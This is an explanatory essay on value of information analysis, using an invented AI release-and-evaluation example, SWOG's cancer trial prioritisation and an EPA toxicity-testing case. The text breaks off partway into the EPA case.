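# Value of information analysis for choosing research and evaluations on AI risk

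## How to put a value on information before a decision

Value of information analysis estimates, before a study is run, how much it would improve a decision. A health service can use it to decide whether a clinical trial is worth funding, and a company about to release an AI model could use it to decide whether another month of testing is worthwhile. The value of information (VOI) is the average payoff from learning something and then choosing, minus the average payoff from choosing now. If none of a study's possible results would change the choice, its VOI is zero, even if people would learn from it.

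Statisticians and management scientists developed the method in the 1950s and 1960s. The classic early treatment is *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* by Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), two professors at Harvard's business school who wanted to work out the economics of taking a sample. They complained that most statisticians only nominally acknowledged consequences, then settled matters with the numbers .05 and .95, treating them with "superstitious awe". Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966) calculated the value of single pieces of knowledge. Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract, unsure of both its own costs and the lowest rival bid. If the company knew the rival bid, it would bid just below it, or stay out if that price did not cover its expected costs. The knowledge is worth the average profit from doing this minus the average profit from the best bid the company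 could make without it.

### What goes into the calculation

Raiffa and Schlaifer began by listing what an analyst has to write down: the acts open to the decision-maker, the states the world might be in, the experiments on offer and the results each might give. The analyst also needs a utility (a number for how good each combination of these would be) and the probabilities of the states and results. The probabilities a person holds before seeing evidence are the prior, and the ones they hold afterwards are the posterior. The analyst uses Bayes' theorem to get from the prior to the posterior.

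They then distinguished two problems that are easy to confuse. In terminal analysis, the result is already in, and the decision-maker takes the act with the highest expected utility under the posterior. VOI is preposterior analysis, which is done while the experiment is still only a proposal. The analyst works out which act would be best after each possible result, then averages the payoffs of those acts, weighting each result by how probable it looks today.

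The decision-maker has to draw up the list of acts without a formula. Raiffa and Schlaifer thought it hopeless to search for the best of all possible courses of action, and held that the decision-maker has to start by picking a few contenders on intuition. This choice affects how much a study appears to be worth, because a study is valuable insofar as it could change which listed act someone chooses. If a company leaves "delay the release" off the list, tests that would have argued for delay will look worthless.

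### A release decision

In this invented example, a developer has trained an AI model and estimates a 10% chance that it is dangerous. The developer can release it in the standard way or with extra safeguards, which make misuse or theft harder but have some downside for the developer or the users. All the numbers are illustrative, in arbitrary units.

| | Model is safe (90%) | Model is dangerous (10%) | Expected payoff |
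|---|---|---|---|
| Standard release | 100 | −1000 | −10 |
| Release with extra safeguards | 60 | −40 | 50 |

Standard release has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1000 = −10, and release with safeguards has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 40 = 50. A developer who must decide today therefore adds the safeguards, but there is a 90% chance that they are unnecessary and reduce the payoff by 40 units.

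Suppose instead that the developer could learn whether the model is safe before deciding. If the model is safe, the best choice is standard release, with a payoff of 100. If it is dangerous, the best choice is to add safeguards, with a payoff of −40. The developer doesn't know in advance which it will learn, so it weights these payoffs by the prior, which gives 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−40) = 86. This is 36 more than the 50 it expects without the information. That difference is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), the expected gain from removing all uncertainty before deciding. The whole gain comes from cases where the model is safe and the developer now avoids adding unnecessary safeguards, since it would have added them to a dangerous model anyway.

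The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the most any study can be worth, because no study can do better than reveal the truth. A test priced at 40 costs more than the EVPI here, so the developer can refuse it without asking how good it is.

In symbols, write u(a, θ) for the payoff of act a in state θ, E for an average over the prior, and maxₐ for the best that any act can achieve. Then, in the form that Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, sets out for decision models generally,

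EVPI = E[maxₐ u(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]

Both terms use the same inputs, but the decision-maker chooses the act after seeing the state in the first term and before seeing it in the second.

### A test that makes mistakes

The developer can buy an evaluation, which tests what the model can do or tends to do, but the information is imperfect because evaluations can miss dangerous models and flag safe ones. Suppose an evaluation flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe, so the evaluation would flag 80 dangerous models and 90 safe ones. A flag therefore raises the probability of danger from 10% to 80/170, or about 47%, and a clear result lowers it to 20/830, or about 2.4%.

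Compared with safeguards, standard release gains 40 units if the model is safe and loses 960 if it is dangerous, so the two options have equal expected payoffs when the probability of danger is 4%. After a flag, the probability is far above 4%, so the developer keeps the safeguards, with an expected payoff of about 12.9. After a clear result, the probability is below 4%, so the developer switches to standard release, with an expected payoff of about 73.5. Weighting these payoffs by the chances of a flag (17%) and a clear result (83%) gives 63.2. The expected payoff without the test was 50, so the test is worth 13.2.

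This is the expected value of sample information (EVSI), the expected gain from a particular imperfect study of a stated design and size. If y stands for the data the study might produce,

EVSI = E{maxₐ E[u(a, θ) | y]} − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]

where the inner average uses the posterior after seeing y and the outer one runs over all the data that might turn up.

A slightly worse test, which catches 60% of dangerous models and still flags 10% of safe ones, is worth nothing. A clear result lowers the probability of danger to 40/850, or about 4.7%, which is less than half the starting probability but still above the 4% threshold for adding safeguards. The developer therefore adds safeguards whatever the result. The test has value only if its detection rate exceeds about 66%, and each percentage point above that adds 0.96 units. A test that caught every dangerous model but still flagged 10% of safe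 ones would be worth 32.4 units, which is 3.6 less than a perfect test because the developer would also put safeguards on the safe models it flagged.

An EVSI figure therefore applies only to the experiment it was calculated for. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot* (2026), a framework for companies deciding which AI pilots to fund, treats EVPI only as an upper bound and requires the EVSI of the specific pilot, with its number of cases stated. One of its examples is a shadow run, in which staff watch an AI system's errors without measuring the value it creates. For the question of value, the EVSI of a shadow run is zero however long it lasts. A company may still fund one to learn about risk, but must give that as the reason.

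### Which unknown, and at what price

The release example has a single unknown. Most real decisions have several, and an analyst wants to know which of them to chase. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the expected gain from learning the exact value of one uncertain quantity, or one group of them, while the rest stay uncertain. Let θ now stand for all the unknowns together and φ for the one in question:

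EVPPI(φ) = E{maxₐ E[u(a, θ) | φ]} − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]

The formula for the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the same as for EVSI, except that the exact value of φ replaces the data. Any study that gives information only about φ is worth at most the EVPPI, and its value approaches that limit as the sample grows.

*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) works through an engineer's choice between three systems for protecting against an uncertain load. The systems cost 13, 15 and 17 million euros, and their expected damages add 5.31, 0.84 and 0.12 million. The middle system is the best choice because it has the lowest expected total cost, 15.84 million. The engineer is uncertain about how much load each system can bear, a parameter governing the loads, and how much a failure would cost. Learning the exact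 capacity of the cheapest system would be worth 459,000 euros. Learning the load parameter would be worth 336,000, the capacity of the middle system 81,000, and the cost of failure only 2,000, even though the standard deviation of that cost is a third of its mean.

Learning the capacity of the most expensive system is worth nothing. Even if that system never failed, it would cost 17 million, which is more than the middle system costs with damages included, so no finding about its capacity could make it the best choice. An engineer could be very unsure of that capacity and still have no reason to investigate it.

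The values of individual questions also don't necessarily add up to the value of answering them all. The five figures sum to 878,000 euros, but learning all five quantities together would be worth 920,000 euros, because two findings can jointly justify a switch that neither would justify alone. In other problems the sum is too high, because either of two studies could be enough to prompt the same switch. A research budget that funds questions in order of EVPPI can therefore undervalue or overvalue a combination of studies.

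Straub and colleagues also separate uncertainty that study can reduce from plain chance. The largest load that will strike the system is a matter of chance, and no one can learn it today. Including it among the unknowns raises EVPI to 2.3 million euros, which is more value than any research could deliver, so they recommend quoting the 0.92 million instead. The same distinction applies to the release example. The −1000 is best read as an average over the cases where someone successfully misuses the model and the cases where no one does, and no evaluation before release could settle which will happen.

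That leaves the cost of the study. The expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) is what remains of EVSI after paying for it, delay included:

ENBS = EVSI − full cost of the study

To use invented figures again, if the 80% test costs 4 units in staff and computing, and delaying the release while it runs loses another 5, the developer nets 4.2. If the delay loses 10, ENBS is −0.8 and the developer should release with safeguards today. When a decision repeats, the gain has to be scaled up. *Prioritisation and design of clinical trials* explains that a medical analyst multiplies EVSI by the number of patients who could benefit before subtracting the cost of the trial. The guide uses EVPPI first, to decide what a study should measure and so what kind of study it should be. A randomised trial is suitable if the important uncertainty is about how well a treatment works, and a cohort study if it is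 about how common the disease is. The guide then uses EVSI and ENBS to judge a particular design.

These definitions assume a decision, but they can be extended. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research in health* also applies them to estimation problems, where the benefit is a more precise estimate. Forecasters have a related measure, belief-based VOI, which is the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about some outcome, whether or not anyone acts on it.

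### When a study is worth nothing

By this arithmetic, a study has value only if its result is uncertain, some possible result could change the choice, and that change would matter.

A test is informative only if its result is uncertain in advance. This rules out tests so lenient that every model passes and tests so strict that every model fails. Such a test may be impressive work, but everyone can predict its result, so running it cannot change a probability estimate.

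The 60% test had no value because its result could not change the choice. A result can also fail to change the choice for reasons unrelated to the quality of the test. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) models a company that uses an AI agent and pays people to score its performance. If the company has no engineers free to make repairs, or has fixed the repair schedule in advance, the scores have no value and the company loses what it spends on them, however many sessions the raters score. If repairs were free and unlimited, the company would fix everything regardless of the scores, so they would again have no value. The scores are valuable between these extremes. For example, if the company can make only one repair and has two candidate faults, knowing which is worse is worth the difference between them. These results are deduced from a model, and the company data in the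 paper do not test them. But they suggest that a manager could check the queue for repairs. If findings pile up waiting for an engineer, the company is short of repair capacity, and more evaluation will add little.

In the release example, if the company has already announced the date and form of the release and will not change them, the EVSI of every evaluation is zero, even for excellent ones. The company may have other reasons to run them, such as keeping a record or meeting a legal duty, and it would be more honest to state those reasons.

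An evaluation result can also lose its value if the decision comes too late. Zhang and Esposito studied an agent that conducts job interviews, using 2,611 scored recordings, and found that its reliability drifted between logged updates. They estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty from this drift is as large as the biggest change they saw from any update, though they call this estimate imprecise. If a company evaluates such an agent in March and decides in May, the agent's reliability may have changed in the meantime.

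People who ask only whether a finding "could change the decision" can easily overlook how much the change matters. In the case of the three protection systems, learning the load parameter would change the engineer's choice with probability 0.37, and learning the capacity of the cheapest system would change it with probability 0.36. Learning the capacity is still worth over a third more, because the switches it prompts save more money.

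### When no single prior can be defended

The least certain number in the release example is the 10% prior. Suppose the developer's advisers could reasonably defend any figure from 1% to 20%. The value of information then becomes a range. EVPI is 9.6 at a prior of 1% and 32 at a prior of 20%, but it peaks at 38.4 when the prior is 4% and the developer is indifferent between the two acts. Iskandar proves that EVPI is concave in the prior, so its lowest value is always at an extreme of the set of priors, while its highest may be in the interior. An analyst who checks only the most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates can therefore badly understate what information might be worth.

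The value of an imperfect test varies even more erratically with the developer's initial estimate of the probability of danger. The 80% test is worth 3.7 units to a developer who starts at 1%, since a flag would lead that developer to add safeguards. It is worth 13.2 at 10%. At 20% it is worth nothing, because even a clear result leaves the probability of danger at about 5.3%, and the developer would keep the safeguards on. Two people who agree about the test and every payoff can therefore disagree about whether to run it if their initial estimates differ.

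Iskandar distinguishes this range from the value of the information to someone who follows a rule for acting without a single prior. One cautious rule is to judge each act by its lowest expected payoff across all the admissible priors. A developer who follows it is guaranteed an average of 40 from the safeguards and would be guaranteed 72 with perfect information, so the information is worth 32. This value falls inside the range, but Iskandar shows that it can also exceed every value in the range, so the range alone does not determine what the information is worth to a cautious decision-maker.

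### Why free information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker

None of the values so far has been negative before costs. A theorem guarantees this, and it also answers an old puzzle about evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) quotes the version that the Polish logician Hosiasson published in 1931. Somebody draws a card from a full pack and lays it face down. The chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. Then you notice a mark on the back, and you know that only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards, so the chance is now 1/5. The puzzle is why anyone should prefer the second probability when each is correct given what it takes into account.

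In a three-page note of 1967, the statistician I. J. Good argued for gathering more evidence before acting because doing so has at least as high an expected utility as acting without it. Hosiasson had earlier given a closely related argument about repeated bets, and Leonard Savage proved the result in 1954. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had also left a proof among his papers, but it appeared only decades later.

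The proof is short. List everything the developer could do with the 80% test in hand. There are two results and two acts, which makes four strategies:

- Standard release whatever the result: −10
- Safeguards whatever the result: 50
- Standard release if clear, safeguards if flagged: 63.2
- Safeguards if clear, standard release if flagged: −23.2

The first two are what the developer could have done without any test. The longer list still includes them, so its best item cannot be worse than the best item on the shorter list. Good's algebra shows the same for any number of results. After each possible result, the act that is best given that result is at least as good as the act that looked best beforehand. Averaged over all the results, weighted by their probabilities, acting after seeing the result is therefore at least as good as acting without it. The gain is strictly positive unless a single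 act is best, or tied for best, after every possible result.

Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, derives the value of information from a curve that plots the expected payoff of the best action against the probability of danger. In the release example, the curve is two straight lines that meet at 4%, and in general it bends upwards. A test moves the probability up or down but leaves its average unchanged. In the example, the probability rises to 47% in 17% of cases and falls to 2.4% in the other 83%, which averages to the original 10%. Because the curve bends upwards, spreading the probability this way can raise the average payoff but cannot lower it.

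The guarantee covers only the average outcome expected beforehand, so running the test can still lead to disaster. Without the test, this developer always adds safeguards and never suffers the worst outcome, −1000. With the test, 20 models in every 1,000 are dangerous, pass, and are released without safeguards. Given these payoffs, the developer is still right to run the test. If the −1000 leaves out harm to other people, that conclusion does not extend to them.

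In the early 1950s, David Blackwell worked out when one experiment is better than another for everybody. Experiment B is a garbling of experiment A if someone who saw only A's result could imitate B by adding random errors to it. Blackwell proved that every expected-utility maximiser, whatever their payoffs, does at least as well with A as with B if and only if B is a garbling of A. The 60% test is a garbling of the 80% test, because randomly keeping about 74% of the 80% test's flags and turning about 3% of its clear results into flags reproduces the 60% test's error rates. So no developer has reason to prefer the 60% test at the same price.

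Most pairs of experiments can't be ranked this way. A second test might catch 95% of dangerous models but also flag 40% of safe ones. At a prior of 10%, this test is worth 16.8 and the 80% test is worth 13.2. At a prior of 1%, the second test is worth nothing, because a flag from it is too weak as evidence to change the decision, while the 80% test is still worth 3.7. Which evaluation is better depends on who is deciding, what they believe, and what is at stake.

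### What the theorem assumes

It sounds like a platitude that one should look before leaping when looking is free. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, argue that it is nothing of the kind, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the general conclusion clearly false. Neither finds a slip in the algebra. Their quarrel is with what goes into it, which can be laid out as follows:

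- Looking costs nothing in money, time or lost opportunity.
- The decision-maker maximises expected utility, now and later.
- The decision-maker updates by Bayes' theorem, and knows beforehand that this will happen.
- The possible results exclude one another, and whoever sees one can tell which it was.
- Looking does not alter the events on which the success of any act depends.
- The same acts, with the same payoffs, remain open afterwards.

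Some of these cases don't conflict with the theorem. Any loss from delay, for example, is subtracted in the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS), and the theorem doesn't guarantee that ENBS is positive. Other cases are open to serious dispute. A person who dislikes a wide spread of outcomes more than expected utility theory permits may prefer not to get the information, and several respectable theories of rational choice allow that preference.

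The fourth assumption may not hold, although it looks the safest. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock face without markings, whose hand points in one of 60 directions. A glance tells you the position to within one step either way. If the hand is at 53, your evidence leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so you lean towards "even" when the truth is odd. The same happens at every position. If you are then offered a bet on odd and a bet on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins, you will buy the losing one every time, because you cannot tell exactly what the glance revealed. Whether perception works like this is debatable, but evaluators who cannot say exactly what a test result has ruled out are in a similar position.

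For an AI developer, the fifth and sixth assumptions are the least likely to hold, because they effectively assume that no one else reacts to what the decision-maker does. Rivals, regulators and attackers may change their behavior once they learn what a test found, or even that someone ran it. Information can then leave whoever gathered it worse off, even if it was free.

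## Choosing which cancer trials to fund

SWOG is a network of cancer researchers that runs clinical trials in the US, largely on public money. Its members propose more trials than it can afford, so its leaders have to choose. Health economists worked with SWOG on two projects to find out whether VOI could help. In the first, Carlson, Thariani and colleagues, in *Value of Information Analysis within a Stakeholder-Driven Research Prioritization Process*, compared three candidates for a large study:

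- ERCC1 testing measures the activity of a gene in lung tumors. After surgeons have removed an early-stage tumor, the result could help decide whether the patient should have platinum-based chemotherapy.
- EGFR testing detects mutations in advanced lung cancer. It could help decide which patients should take the drug erlotinib once their first chemotherapy is over.
- Tumor markers are substances in the blood that may give early warning that a breast cancer has returned. Some doctors already ordered these tests, without good evidence that they helped.

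A panel of 13 people chose these three from a longer list. The panel included patient advocates, insurers, test developers, a regulator, policy-makers and practising oncologists. They ranked ERCC1 first, EGFR second and the tumor markers third, using criteria such as likely benefits, harms and the need for a trial. The economists then calculated what perfect information about each test would be worth, and asked the panel to rank the tests again.

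### From one patient to a population

A cancer test can lengthen life, spoil some of it with needless treatment and cost money, so the economists needed a single unit for all three. They measured health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health or a longer period in poorer health. They then chose a price K that society would pay for one QALY and calculated the net benefit of each option:

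Net benefit = K × QALYs − cost

Carlson and colleagues set K at $150,000 per QALY. At that value, a treatment that adds half a QALY and costs $60,000 has a net benefit of $15,000. Dividing by K converts this benefit to 0.1 QALYs. If K were $100,000, the same treatment would have a net benefit of −$10,000, so whether a treatment looks worthwhile can depend on K.

The inputs to such a model, such as how much a treatment extends survival, are uncertain. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution and simulates. In each run, the computer draws one value for every uncertain input and works out the net benefit of every option. After thousands of runs, the option with the highest average is the best choice on current evidence. Five invented runs are enough to show how EVPI comes out of this, with net benefit in thousands of dollars per patient:

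| Run | Old treatment | New treatment | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 58 | 58 |
| 2 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 54 | 54 |
| 4 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 5 | 50 | 62 | 62 |
| Average | 50 | 52 | 54.8 |

The new treatment has the higher average, so a decision-maker who must choose now takes it and expects 52. Someone who knew which run described the real world would pick the better treatment each time and expect 54.8. The EVPI is the difference, 2.8, or $2,800 per patient. It also equals the expected loss from choosing now, since the new treatment is the wrong choice in two runs out of five and loses 7 on average in those runs (0.4 × 7 = 2.8).

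Carlson and colleagues presented their results in this second form, then multiplied them by the number of patients who would face the decision over ten years, discounting future patients by 3% a year. For ERCC1, they analyzed stage I and stage II cancers separately because standard care differs, but used the same number of patients for each.

| Test | Chance that today's choice is wrong | Average loss if wrong | Patients over ten years | Population EVPI |
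|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCC1, stage I | 26% | $47,300 | 234,051 | $2.8 billion |
| ERCC1, stage II | 42% | $22,500 | 234,051 | $2.2 billion |
| Tumor markers | 43% | $11,700 | 416,746 | $2.1 billion |
| EGFR | 12% | $1,600 | 170,253 | $33 million |

ERCC1 in stage I was the most valuable decision to study. Doctors were more likely to be wrong about tumor markers, but a mistake about ERCC1 would cause four times as much loss. EGFR ranked last on every measure because existing trials had already established its effects fairly well and the remaining mistakes would cause little loss.

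After seeing these figures, the panel kept ERCC1 first but moved the tumor markers above EGFR. Seven of the 13 members said the analysis had changed their ranking, and all 13 said they would use such an analysis again. Some said they had underrated the markers because they saw them as an old, misused technology. The health system is wasting money on the markers if they don't work, and a large number of women could benefit if they do. The new ranking and the members' answers are modest evidence that the figures changed minds, since the panel was small and no comparison group re-ranked the tests without seeing the figures. The exercise took seven researchers about seven months of part-time work and cost about $250,000.

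### How much depends on the population and the horizon

Multiplying the first two columns of figures gives an EVPI per patient of about $12,300 for ERCC1 in stage I, $9,450 for ERCC1 in stage II, $5,030 for the tumor markers and $190 for EGFR. The tumor markers' EVPI per patient is little more than half that of ERCC1 in stage II, and their total EVPI is nearly as high only because breast cancer is so common.

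The value of the marker study depends as much on the ten-year horizon, which Carlson and colleagues chose as a rough midpoint for how long a new technology takes to spread. If the number of breast cancer patients stays level from year to year, a five-year horizon cuts the study's value from $2.1 billion to $1.1 billion, and a twenty-year horizon raises it to $3.7 billion. If the study takes five years of a ten-year horizon to report, it can help only the patients who come later, and its value falls to a little under $1 billion.

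These changes would not make EGFR competitive, since its value is about a sixtieth of the markers', but they could easily reorder the closer candidates. If ERCC1 testing became obsolete after nine years instead of ten, its value for stage II would fall to $2.0 billion, below that of the markers. A funder can therefore trust the large gaps in a table like this far more than the small ones.

Analysts also choose whom to count as affected. *Image-guided navigation for locally advanced primary and locally recurrent rectal cancer*, a Dutch analysis of a surgical technique, counts 1,384 patients a year with locally advanced primary cancer and 250 with locally recurrent cancer. If information were worth the same to each patient, research on the primary cancer would be worth about five and a half times as much as research on the recurrent cancer. The analysis counts only patients in the Netherlands,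 but surgeons elsewhere could use the same findings, so its totals understate the information's worldwide value.

All these figures are EVPIs, so they are only upper limits. *Evaluating a proposed SWOG trial of breast cancer tumor markers*, a 2011 conference abstract, also estimates the EVSI for one of the three candidates. The estimated EVPI was $1.7 billion, and the EVSI ranged from $0.25 billion with 100 patients to $1.3 billion with 9,000. The uncertainties that mattered most were whether earlier detection prolongs survival, how much testing and false alarms reduce quality of life, and how far doctors depart from the guidelines.

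### Finding which input matters

An analyst can rank uncertainties like these by their EVPPI, but the obvious way to calculate it is slow.

Suppose the input is the survival gain from early detection. The analyst draws one possible value for it and runs the model perhaps 1,000 times with that value fixed, drawing the other inputs afresh each time. The analyst then averages the net benefit of each option over those runs and records the highest average. Repeating this for 1,000 values of the survival gain takes a million runs. The EVPPI is the mean of the 1,000 recorded averages minus the expected net benefit of the best choice today. Using fewer runs per value saves time, but the averages become noisier, and picking the highest of several noisy averages tends to overstate the EVPPI.

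EVSI has the same nested structure, with simulated trial results in place of the exact value. Strong, Brennan and Oakley (2013), in *Fast efficient computation of expected value of sample information*, blamed this burden for the small number of published EVSI analyses and proposed a shortcut using regression. The same three researchers published a version for EVPPI in 2014. It needs only the runs that the analyst has already made to calculate EVPI:

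1. For each option, plot the net benefit in every run against the value of the survival gain in that run.
2. Fit a smooth curve through each plot. The scatter around the curve comes from the other inputs, so the height of the curve estimates the average net benefit if the survival gain were known to have that value.
3. For each run, read off the curves at that run's survival gain and take the highest.
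4. Average these figures over all the runs and subtract the highest average net benefit of any single option.

In symbols, if ĝₐ is the fitted curve for option a, φₛ is the value of the input in run s, and there are S runs,

EVPPI ≈ (1/S) Σₛ maxₐ ĝₐ(φₛ) − maxₐ (1/S) Σₛ ĝₐ(φₛ)

If one option's curve lies above the others everywhere, the two terms are equal and the input is not worth learning on its own, however steep the curves are. The value comes from places where the curves cross. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* cautions that a straight line is not adequate in general, because a model's output rarely changes in proportion to its inputs. To value several inputs together, an analyst has to fit a surface instead of a curve, which takes a more elaborate regression. According to *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, the *voi*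 package for the statistical software R switches methods at five inputs.

### Why Claxton rejected significance tests

In the five-run example, the new treatment is better on average but has only a 60% chance of being better. Claxton (1999) argued in *The irrelevance of inference* that a health service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Medical researchers would normally keep the old treatment because the difference isn't significant, which Claxton considered a mistake. Uncertainty matters for a separate decision, which is whether to pay for more research.

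*Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* (2020), a statistician's defence of this view, gives the reasons. Patients will receive one treatment or the other, so nobody can put off the choice, and keeping the old treatment is also a decision with consequences. A QALY lost by withholding a good treatment counts the same as one lost by adopting a bad one. Which treatment is current practice is also irrelevant, whereas a significance test puts the whole burden of proof on the new one. In the example, keeping the old treatment costs an expected $2,000 per patient, or $20 million a year with 10,000 patients annually.

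One might hope to reconcile the two approaches by choosing a better significance threshold than the usual 5%. Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, shows that no threshold will do it. Suppose a study estimates the benefit of an innovation as θ̂ with standard error s, and the innovation costs C in the same units. A significance test adopts it if θ̂ > A × s, where A is the threshold. A Bayesian whose prior for the benefit is a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ₀, adopts it if the posterior mean exceeds the cost, which works out as

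θ̂ > C × (1 + s²/σ₀²)

As the study grows, s shrinks towards zero. The Bayesian then adopts if the benefit exceeds the cost, while any positive benefit is enough for approval under the significance test, even one smaller than the cost. No single value of A makes the two rules agree for studies of every size.

The weakest premise in Claxton's argument is that adoption leaves the other choices open. Once a treatment becomes standard, doctors may think it unethical to withhold it from half the patients in a trial, and hospitals may have spent money that they can't get back. Suppose that in the example a two-year study would reveal the truth, and that the treatment will be relevant for ten years. Adding up net benefit without discounting, for one patient treated each year:

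- Adopt now and never learn the truth: $520,000
- Keep the old treatment during the study, then choose: $538,400
- Adopt now, run the study anyway and switch back if necessary: $542,400

Claxton's rule is right if the third course is possible. If adopting the new treatment now would prevent the study, it is better to wait, even though that treatment has the higher mean, unless the study would take about six years or more. Health economists at the University of York, where Claxton works, have since added this consideration to the framework. Their submission to REF 2021, the UK's assessment of university research, lists whether a health service can withdraw approval once research results are reported as one of the relevant considerations. Taking this into account changes Claxton's rule but doesn't bring back the significance test, because the case for waiting depends on what the study could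 reveal and how soon, which a significance level does not measure.

### When doctors follow a different rule

The second SWOG project assessed actual trial proposals instead of broad topics. Bennette (2015), in *Prioritizing research*, developed a quicker method using nine proposals that SWOG had already reviewed. Each model had at most three states: before the event the trial measured (such as the cancer returning), after that event, and death. The proposals contained no usable prior evidence on how well the treatments worked, so Bennette started from the record of past trials. About 60% of those had found the new treatment at least marginally better, and about 25% had found an effect as large as the researchers hoped for. Each model took four to five hours to build. The method suited eight of the nine proposals. It didn't suit the ninth because the treatments differed mainly in their effect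 on quality of life, but the trial would have measured only survival.

SWOG's doctors did not accept Claxton's rule. Most thought physicians choose treatments for their health benefits alone, and they wanted to be at least 80% sure that a new treatment was better before changing practice. Bennette built both into the simulation, because a trial can help patients only through what doctors do with its results.

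In the five-run example, doctors who insist on 80% certainty would keep the old treatment, with a net benefit of 50. Perfect information would raise the net benefit to 54.8, so the information is worth 4.8 instead of 2.8. The extra 2 comes from getting doctors to adopt a treatment that already looked better on average. Bennette cautions that analysts may need to separate the value of new evidence from the value of acting on existing evidence, which a health service might achieve more cheaply than by running a trial.

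A decision rule can also affect which study is best. *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld, 2026) models a small pilot trial that must pass a significance test before anyone will fund a larger one. The pilot should recruit a representative sample of patients if the budget is large, but when the budget is very small it does the most good by recruiting from a single group, because a mixed sample is less likely to produce a clear enough signal to pass the test.

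Because the simulated doctors ignored cost, some trials had a negative value. One proposal would have tested an antibody added to standard hormone therapy for advanced breast cancer. Bennette valued its expected health benefits at $6.6 billion, using $100,000 per QALY, but the total was about −$0.7 billion after subtracting treatment costs. Free information cannot lower expected utility for someone who maximises it, but these doctors maximise health, while the economists also subtract costs. A successful trial would lead the doctors to prescribe a drug that costs more than its benefits are worth at $100,000 per QALY. For a trial of more extensive bladder cancer surgery, including costs only reduced the value from $3.3 billion to $3.1 billion.

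Researchers complained that this unfairly penalized them for drug prices they did not control. Others replied that ignoring prices would be "naïve and shortsighted". Those who studied rare cancers objected that multiplying by the number of patients would always favor common cancers, when part of SWOG's mission was to run trials that drug companies would not. The economists responded by reporting health benefits separately from costs, and value per patient alongside the total. The committee could then see how much expected benefit it would give up by favoring a rare cancer, though this did not settle what a fair allocation would be.

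### What the committee did with the figures

Carlson, Kim and colleagues then tried the method on pending decisions (*Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, 2018). Between February 2015 and December 2016, SWOG's executive committee scored nine new proposals from 1 (best) to 5, looked at the VOI estimates, and scored the proposals again. Each estimate took less than a week, according to PCORI, the research institute that paid for the project.

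Seven of the nine scores got worse, one improved and one stayed the same, but the committee did not reverse any decision to approve or reject. All five proposals with a negative value scored worse the second time, as expected, but so did two of the four with a positive value, including a breast cancer trial valued at $2.4 billion. The researchers found no association between a proposal's value and how far its score moved. The committee never rescored proposals without the estimates, so some of the change may have come from scoring the proposals a second time.

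The proposal with the highest estimated value, $16.4 billion, was a trial for cancers whose original site is unknown. The committee scored it 4.00 both before and after seeing that figure, which tied it for the worst final score.

In a survey at the end, 87% of members called feasibility very or extremely important to their decisions, and 27% said the same of VOI. Feasibility matters because a trial that can't recruit enough patients will deliver little of its estimated value. Bennette examined 787 publicly sponsored cancer trials that opened between 2000 and 2011 and found that 145 (18%) had closed or were still running with less than half the patients they needed. An EVSI calculated as if the trial were certain to finish is therefore too high, and Bennette proposed adjusting EVSI for the risk that the trial won't finish.

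## Quick or thorough toxicity tests for chemicals at the US EPA

A completed study can still come too late to do much good. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faces this problem with industrial chemicals, because people usually go on absorbing a chemical while scientists test it. According to EPA's *Value of Information Case Study on the Human Health and Economic Trade-offs* (2023), a draft for outside review, about 42,000 chemicals are in active commercial use in the US. Only 15% of them have data from standard repeated-dose animal studies, and 1.8% have a published federal assessment of how much is safe.

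The agency compared two ways to assess a chemical with no toxicity data:

- In the long study, researchers dose rats or mice for up to two years and examine their organs for damage. The EPA assumed that this takes four years and costs $4 million, and that the health assessment takes another four years.
- In the quick study, researchers dose rats for five days and measure gene activity in twelve tissues. They look for the lowest dose that disturbs a group of related genes, without working out what disease might follow. This takes about six months and costs $200,000. The EPA's name for the resulting assessment is the EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product (ETAP).

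Both produce an estimate of the daily dose that people can take in without appreciable risk, but the quick estimate is less certain.

*A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) describes a classic VOI analysis by Lave and colleagues, which compared lifetime rodent studies with no testing and found that the studies were not cost-effective for most chemicals. EPA (2023) pointed out in a presentation that earlier work in toxicology had not explicitly considered how long the data take to collect. Hagiwara and colleagues built a framework that does, and the EPA applied it to its own choice between quick and thorough toxicity tests.

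### From a dose to a decision

The framework treats the dose people receive and the dose that would harm them as varying from person to person, each following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The share of the population harmed is then

R = Φ[(μₑ − μₜ) / √(σₑ² + σₜ²)]

where μₑ is the logarithm of the typical dose received, μₜ is the logarithm of the dose that would harm a typical person, σₑ and σₜ measure how much people differ in each, and Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to that point.

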